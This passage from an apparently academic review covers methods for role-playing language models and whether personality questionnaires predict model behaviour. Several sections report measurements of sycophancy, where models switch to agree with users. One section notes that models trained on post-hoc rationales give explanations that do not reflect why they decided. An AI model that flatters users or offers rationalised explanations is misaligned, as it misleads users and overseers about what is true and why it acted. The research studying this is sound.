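The researchers also tested more directly whether the models' thoughts resemble the character's. They removed 405 passages of characters' thoughts from the novels of *A Song of Ice and Fire* and had models reconstruct them. Human annotators rated from 1 to 5 how much of the original each reconstruction covered, and the best average was 3.2. The best average was 4.4 on a second set, whose reference thoughts came from fans' and experts' analyses. GPT-4o had processed those analyses, which may have made the references easier for other models to match.

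In one hidden passage, Queen Cersei asks Ned Stark whether he loves his children, and he wonders what he would do if another child threatened them. He does not know, and prays that he will never find out. Such thoughts are difficult for a model that reasons in order to choose an option, because it is likely to have him reach a conclusion. Three literary experts who examined samples of the generated thoughts found them more logical than the originals but emotionally simpler. The models expressed anger and fear better than divided loyalty or suppressed guilt.

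### Training a model to think in character

Prompting a model to reason leaves the form of the reasoning largely to the model. In *Thinking in Character*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to think as the character. They reminded a larger reasoning model of the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives as it generated thoughts and replies, then trained Llama on these outputs.

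They then taught it to suit its style of thinking to the situation. For a logical problem, thoughts that concentrate on facts were the good example and thoughts full of character detail the bad one. For a lively scene, it was the other way round. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the good and bad examples, training minimises

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(p⁺ − p⁻)))

The loss shrinks as the model comes to favour the good example. The results come from two benchmarks, CharacterBench and SocialBench. In CharacterBench, a judge model scores the replies, here on 13 measures such as memory, behaviour and human-likeness. SocialBench consists mostly of multiple-choice questions with fixed answers.

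| Version of Llama-3-8B | CharacterBench (judge model) | SocialBench (fixed answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary role-play | 3.19 | 57.2 |
| The same, told to reason | 3.19 | 57.8 |
| Trained on general reasoning | 3.57 | 61.1 |
| The same, reasoning suppressed | 3.49 | 59.2 |
| The same, reasoning kept short | 3.51 | 59.9 |
| The same, forced to reason for longer | 3.05 | 61.5 |
| Trained to think in character | 3.69 | 65.4 |

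Telling the ordinary model to reason made almost no difference. Training on general reasoning raised the judge's score by 0.38 points, and 0.30 of that remained when the researchers suppressed the reasoning. So most of the improvement in the replies came from the training, which also included a stronger model's answers, not from reasoning before each reply. On SocialBench, about half of the gain remained with reasoning suppressed.

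Forcing the model to keep reasoning, by inserting words such as "wait" whenever it would have stopped, lowered the judge's score by about half a point but slightly raised accuracy on the fixed questions. Long reasoning can therefore help a model choose what a character would do while making it sound less like that character. A tester who used only one of these benchmarks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

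Some of the same researchers later used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and is rewarded for good ones. In *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model first has to state which of ten aspects of the character, such as knowledge, worldview or emotion, matter at that moment, and describe them. It is rewarded for naming the right aspects, for describing them in words close to a reference description, and for giving a reply that shares wording with a reference reply.

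Some characters earn high rewards more easily than others and could have dominated the training. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the characters into seven groups and converted each reward r into (r − μ)/s, where μ and s are the running average and standard deviation of that kind of reward in the character's group.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the CharacterBench score rose from 3.726 to 3.832 and the SocialBench score from 72.7 to 76.9 per cent. The SocialBench gain is better evidence because the 650 training examples came from CharacterBench. The judge's scores improved most for memory (3.94 to 4.44) and factual accuracy (2.36 to 2.69), while human-likeness fell slightly. These results compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they cannot show how much of the gain depends on stating the important aspects before each reply.

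The 2026 study also makes the earlier method, training a model to think in character, look less effective. On Qwen2.5-7B, this method raised the CharacterBench score by only 0.011 over the untrained model, though the SocialBench score rose by 2.4 points. The large gain in the first study was over a version of Llama that had received only ordinary role-play training. That kind of training lowered Qwen's CharacterBench score, so it may be a weak baseline.

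### General reasoning against reasoning from memories

Li and colleagues, who built MemRole, made a more direct comparison of three ways of answering. The model replied at once, reasoned step by step in no set order, or followed a fixed order: understand the situation, find relevant memories and work out their influence on the character, then plan the reply. They first tested these with prompts alone, then trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on the same replies paired with each kind of reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored the results from 0 to 100.

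| Model | Reasoning | Dialogue | Use of memories | Consistency of motives and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | None | 42.44 | 42.03 | 42.38 |
| | General | 43.93 | 44.26 | 43.11 |
| | From memories | 43.87 | 44.78 | 44.34 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | None | 48.50 | 45.93 | 54.38 |
| | General | 49.85 | 48.46 | 58.81 |
| | From memories | 52.03 | 51.58 | 59.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | None | 44.17 | 42.84 | 44.36 |
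| | General | 45.73 | 44.51 | 46.69 |
| | From memories | 46.79 | 46.22 | 48.18 |

General reasoning helped in every comparison, which does not fit the claim that it tends to disrupt role-play. Reasoning from memories usually helped more, but its advantage in dialogue appeared only with the larger model or after training. The judge read the replies without the reasoning, so impressive reasoning alone could not have raised the scores. But the judge did score how well the replies used memories, which the fixed order requires the model to do.

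These are all judgements of fidelity. MemRole's higher accuracy on LifeChoice and CroSS-MR is more objective, but it results from the whole training programme, so we can't tell what the reasoning contributed.

The thoughts in MemRole's training data were written to fit answers already given in the novels. A model saw the character's original reply and wrote reasoning that could have led to it, with an instruction not to copy the reply. Li and colleagues checked 2,000 of these explanations for scenes in which the novel states the character's thoughts or motives. An automatic judge accepted 84.4 per cent as faithful to the scene, the memories and the plan, so about one in six failed even with that evidence in the text. In other scenes, a plausible but wrong motive would be harder to notice.

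Such explanations can still be useful for training, just as a student can learn from a worked solution whose author already knew the answer. But a model trained this way learns to produce reasoning that sounds right for a decision, so its explanation of a new decision is not a reliable record of why the model made it.

### The character's reasons or the model's?

When Tang and colleagues forced their model to keep thinking, one of its scores for sticking to the character's attributes fell from 4.14 to 2.58, and one for behaviour fell from 3.91 to 2.61. Its score for moral stability rose from 4.78 to 4.96. These changes are consistent with the model gradually setting the character aside and returning to an assistant's values. But its human-likeness also fell, so it may instead have produced blander replies, which would be both harmless and out of character.

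The results on fixed-answer questions complicate this. SocialBench includes questions about characters with negative social preferences in groups, which an assistant's default answers should rarely match. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on these from 45.5 to 57.2 per cent, and training to think in character raised it to 68.5. A model that only substituted the assistant's preferences should have done worse. The model could apparently work out what an unpleasant character would choose, even though it played such characters less convincingly.

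This makes outside reasoning attractive for a personality questionnaire, but it tests what the model understands about Sheldon, as a third-person question does, rather than how well the agent plays him.

A tester could examine the thoughts by giving them to a second copy of the model without the persona or the character's name. For Michael Corleone's decision in LifeChoice, the first copy, playing Michael, would write his thoughts after the attack on his father and stop before deciding. The second copy would then choose among the four options. If the thoughts are about family duty and the enemy's next move, the second copy should choose to kill. If they are about the risks of violence and the value of asking the authorities for help, it will probably choose what it would advise anyone to do.

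## Whether test scores predict behaviour

Suppose an interview test scores an agent playing Sheldon Cooper as highly disagreeable, and a user then tells the agent that the Sun is a planet. If the score has criterion validity, meaning that it predicts behaviour in such situations, the agent should contradict the user. A single correction is weak evidence, though, because the model would probably correct this mistake without a persona. A better test is whether disagreeable characters contradict mistaken users more often than agreeable characters do.

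A single failure is also weak evidence, because Sheldon might let a mistake pass when he is busy or wants a favour. Even in people, broad traits predict single acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20 (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). At a correlation of 0.20, someone in the more disagreeable half has a 56 per cent chance of also being in the half that contradicts more, if both measures are normally distributed.

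Averaging over many acts improves the prediction. If a trait correlates r with each act, and the acts correlate ρ with one another, its correlation with the average of n acts is

R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With r = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the correlation for 20 acts is 0.53. A result near zero over many conversations would therefore show that the score does not predict contradiction in those conditions, though it might still predict something else, such as how rudely Sheldon speaks. The behaviour also has to vary between characters. If a model corrects every mistake whichever character it is playing, no questionnaire can predict which characters will do so more often.

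### The Personality Illusion

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game that measured risk-taking, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some would lose them points. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again preceded by a user's opposing opinion. The researchers counted a switch to the user's side as sycophancy.

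Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, where chance would give 50 per cent. Larger models did somewhat better. Over all links, significant or not, 64 per cent ran in the expected direction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent with GPT-4o and 82 per cent with Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen3 figure was clearly above chance.

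These models were not given characters to play. Each took the tests 27 times, with small changes to a general system prompt, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. This is more like testing one person 27 times than testing 27 people. Traits that barely vary between runs can't predict much, so the weak links between test scores and behaviour are unsurprising.

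The experiment with personas is more relevant to role-play. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable and checked whether they could tell from the scores which runs had this persona. A rise of one standard deviation in a score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β, where β is the score's coefficient. In one comparison, β was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by about 52. For sycophancy it was 0.03, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. Han and colleagues tried three ways of writing the persona, and one gave a significant β for sycophancy, but it was only 0.32. A persona for self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers without reliably changing risk-taking.

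### Asking about the specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, then tested whether the Big Five was too broad by comparing it with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. These questions are about attitudes and intentions towards one particular act, such as whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. In people, intentions measured this way have a correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour.

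The study covered 11 models. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the most predictive Big Five trait for honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking had a correlation of at most 0.07 with behaviour. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better, but not always when the task was in a separate conversation.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
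|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | little change |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The negative correlations for stereotyping mean that runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias showed more bias. The researchers had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it.

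For sycophancy, answering the questions seems to have influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. When the test and the task share a conversation, any answer about standing by its opinions is still in the model's context when a user disagrees with it. The correlation between test scores and behaviour disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. Sycophantic behaviour was also almost uncorrelated between the two set-ups (−0.02), so hardly any score could have predicted it in both.

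InCharacter asks every question in a fresh conversation, so its scores would have to predict what a character does in a different conversation. Across conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour. Giving the models 30 different personas made their self-reports more stable between conversations in most cases, but did not restore the link to behaviour for any of the other nine. The personas varied in occupation and background as well as personality, so some may have given the model little reason to resist a user or give in.

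### Beliefs and money in trust games

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) measured how much trust role-played characters show in a game with money. A character receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The game triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return, so sending more shows more trust. The researchers tested 50 personas on Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The personas had attributes such as age, education, political views and randomly chosen Big Five traits.

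They also asked each model how it expected these attributes to affect trust, for example whether more open people would be more trusting. They then compared the expected order with the amounts the characters sent. The median rank correlation over nine attributes ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The expected order for openness matched the amounts sent in all nine combinations of model and wording, while the correlation for education was negative in all nine. The measure is coarse because an attribute with two levels, such as citizenship, can only produce a correlation of 1 or −1.

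Although the models got the order right, they greatly exaggerated the importance of openness when they predicted amounts in dollars. Openness explained 54 to 56 percentage points more of the variation in their predictions than in the actual games. A model can thus make definite predictions about how an open person behaves and still make little use of them when it plays one.

Putting a model's stated beliefs into the character's prompt had mixed effects. The rank correlation between beliefs and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When the researchers changed the beliefs before adding them, the correlation between the new beliefs and behaviour was no higher than 0.40 for any model. A character given an unusual outlook may therefore agree with its description but act in line with the model's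 original beliefs, so developers would need to check how it behaves.

In games of several rounds, the models also predicted their own next moves. For most combinations of model and opponent, the predictions were less accurate for moves further ahead.

### When agreeable characters do agree more

The best evidence that a questionnaire can predict a played character's behaviour comes from *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, by Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026). They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and tested them on 13 small open models. Each model rated how well 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described a character. It then played that character in replies to 4,950 users who gave an opinion and asked for agreement. Replies scored 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

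In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed significantly more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Correlation of agreeableness with agreement | Average agreement with personas | Agreement without a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
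| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.87 is not comparable to the 0.20 typical of people, because Shah and colleagues averaged over thousands of replies per character, which removes most of the chance variation in single replies. They also chose personas from both extremes, which raises the correlation. The questionnaire would probably predict behaviour much less well among fairly similar characters.

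The differences between characters were also small. Llama's characters averaged 0.05 for agreement, with a standard deviation of 0.08. On a straight-line fit, a character whose questionnaire score for agreeableness was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.12 for agreement, only a third of Llama's score without a persona. The questionnaire ranks Llama's characters well, but even those with high agreeableness scores seldom agree with others.

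Han and colleagues may have found so little effect partly because they compared an agreeable persona with the model's default, whereas Shah and colleagues compared personas with one another. If having any persona makes a model less likely to agree, but agreeableness makes it more likely to, the two effects can cancel out in a comparison with the default. The studies also used different models and tests of sycophancy, so checking this explanation directly would require agreeable, disagreeable and neutral personas in the same test.

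The questionnaire in this study asked about the character ("Is Sheldon kind?") rather than asking the character about itself, so it may mostly measure the wording of the persona. If a persona describes someone as confrontational, that word can lower the kindness rating and also make the replies more combative. The resulting correlation is enough for criterion validity, but a reader might have predicted the replies just as well from the persona alone, in which case the questionnaire adds nothing.

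Shah and colleagues detected agreement mainly by matching keywords, which can misread sarcasm. Their users also gave opinions, many of them on ethics or politics, where agreeing is not necessarily a mistake. The results therefore don't show whether a disagreeable character would correct a false statement or would contradict everybody. To find out, a tester could pair each false statement with a true one and calculate

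selectivity = share of false statements contradicted − share of true statements contradicted

If Sheldon contradicts 90 per cent of the false statements and 10 per cent of the true ones, his selectivity is 0.8. A character who contradicts 90 per cent of both has a selectivity of zero. Both characters are disagreeable, but only Sheldon's contradictions help a user tell which of their statements are false.

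### Choosing an action in a scenario

A situational judgment test describes a realistic situation and asks what the respondent would do. Employers use such tests to select staff. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents one for simulated police officers. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, and a language model produced variations on them. Each scenario offers six reasonable actions, one for each trait in HEXACO, a model of personality that adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. The personas included the Problem Solver, the Tough Cop and the Avoider. Most of the results come from one small model, Gemma-3-4b.

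The officers' choices correlated with their answers to a standard HEXACO questionnaire at between 0.25 and 0.35. The researchers regard this as typical of two tests that measure related traits, but the tests share only about 6 to 12 per cent of their variance. The format may lower the correlation, because an officer who picks the agreeable action cannot also pick the conscientious one, but can score high on both traits in a questionnaire.

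The scenarios predicted results on other tests better than the questionnaire did. Agreeableness correlated with scores on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, at 0.70 when measured by scenarios and 0.51 when measured by self-report. In EmoBench, the model also reads about a situation and answers questions, so the similar format may favour the scenarios. Officers who often chose the honesty-humility option tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Honesty-humility is about being fair and modest rather than knowing facts, so a high score on one need not mean a high score on the other.

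The scenario affected choices much more than the persona did. Differences between scenarios accounted for 38.9 per cent of the variation in choices, while average differences between personas accounted for 3.8 per cent. This is partly realistic, since a patient officer and an impatient one should both act quickly in an emergency. It also means a tester needs many scenarios to tell two personas apart.

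In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) first tested their scenarios on people. They kept 11 in which people's decisions correlated significantly with their questionnaire scores. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness, and are probably somewhat too high because they dropped or rewrote the scenarios that failed. The researchers then measured the gap between questionnaire and decisions as the average squared difference across the five traits, each scored from 1 to 5.

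The gap between self-reports and decisions was 0.445 for people, equivalent to about 0.67 points, and 1.541 for Qwen3-235B, or 1.24 points. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest gap reported for this family, 0.189, but only because it answered near the midpoint on everything. A model can therefore be consistent without having a personality. For most of the 14 models, assigned personas also showed more clearly in self-reports than in decisions.

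Yang and colleagues reduced the gap in 12 of 13 models by having them name their traits, decide which ones were relevant to the situation and plan an action consistent with them. This could help a character act on its persona, but it could also make the character repeat a mistake. If an agent wrongly describes Sheldon as considerate and then plans considerate behaviour, the gap shrinks but the portrayal gets worse.

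Models without personas show a similar mismatch when they give advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 such models on 2,262 scenarios and found that they often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended impulsive actions to users.

In all these scenarios, the agent still gives a single reply saying what it would do or advise. ANIMASK followed characters through whole stories and found almost no relation between interview scores and how often the persona changed a character's decisions.

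### Do the answers group together as people's do?

Researchers can also examine a questionnaire with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers vary together across many respondents. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, but talkativeness is a much weaker predictor of tidiness. In large human samples, Big Five questionnaires produce roughly five groups, one for each trait. This pattern is called the factor structure.

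A group of simulated respondents can have the right average scores and the wrong structure, as this invented example shows.

| Respondent | Talkative | Outgoing | Tidy | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Person B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Person C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent B | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Agent C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
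| Agent D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every item has an average of 3 and the same spread in both groups, so comparing averages would show no difference. Among the people, answers to "talkative" correlate with answers to "outgoing", and "tidy" with "thorough". Among the agents, "talkative" correlates with "tidy", and neither predicts the answer to "outgoing". Agent A gave one extreme answer in each direction, so its extraversion score is 3. That score suggests a moderately sociable character, but it cannot be used to predict how the agent will behave at a party.

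Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 have the same structure as people's answers. They first compared the models' answers without personas with those of about a million people. They reverse-scored the items for which agreement indicates less of a trait, then subtracted the average score on these items from the average on the rest. The difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, so the models tended to agree with opposite statements.

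They then gave the models 100 personas and a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. No model's answers formed the five clean groups found in people's answers, although GPT-4's came closest. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2 when they could see their earlier answers, compared with 0.87 for people. But alpha doesn't measure whether the items of one scale correlate equally well with the items of other scales. If every answer depended only on how likeable the character was, all five scales could have a high alpha while measuring the same thing.

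The personas may have contributed to the poor structure. One described a vegan who does yoga every day, meditates and works in marketing, which reveals little about whether they are talkative or anxious. A model that has to guess may guess differently for each item. The models are also from 2023, and current models with fuller descriptions might produce a different result.

Psychologists call a test measurement invariant if its items relate to the trait in the same way in different groups. *Position* (2025) argues that without this property, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models and people, if models have a personality at all. For fictional characters, another possible reason is that writers often give heroes several virtues and villains several vices, so traits that are nearly unrelated in real people may go together in a cast of characters. An agent that plays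 such a cast perfectly should reproduce the cast's trait structure rather than the human one.

### Trait values instead of a written persona

*Beyond Persona Prompting*, the study that replaces written personas with trait values, tested for the human structure by comparing loadings, which measure how strongly each item belongs to a group. If h and s are an item's loadings in the human and simulated samples, the similarity of a matched pair of groups is

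φ = Σhs / √(Σh² · Σs²)

where the sums run over all the items. A value of 1 means that the patterns of loadings have the same shape, and values from 0.85 to 0.94 conventionally count as fair similarity. The table shows the average over the five traits for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Simulated respondents | Items left out of training | A different questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
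| Persona with traits in words | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Persona with traits as numbers | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Trained trait input | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Personas described in words and personas given as numbers did about equally badly, so the choice between them was not the main problem. The model was very small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might follow a written persona better. The trained method gave similar results on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but that test had no persona for comparison.

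The simulated respondents also completed questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. The scores' correlations with the Big Five resembled published human results, with an average agreement of 0.87. But a fixed pattern that counts neuroticism as bad and the other four traits as good reached 0.82 without using a model. Most of the match could therefore come from favourable answers going together, as social desirability bias would produce.

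A stricter analysis included all five traits at once to isolate what each contributes. In all ten trained versions of the two models, conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership. A general tendency to give favourable answers cannot explain this pattern. The expected trait was the strongest predictor of self-esteem in only five versions and of procrastination in only six.

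For grit, the study could also compare the simulated respondents with 4,029 people who had answered the same items. Grit's correlation with conscientiousness was almost the same in both groups, at 0.54 for the simulated respondents and 0.56 for the people. Its correlation with openness was 0.37 for the simulated respondents but only 0.08 for the people, a difference that a check of the expected link with conscientiousness alone would have missed. Because all four outside measures are questionnaires, the study does not show whether a simulated respondent who reports procrastinating would actually put off a task.
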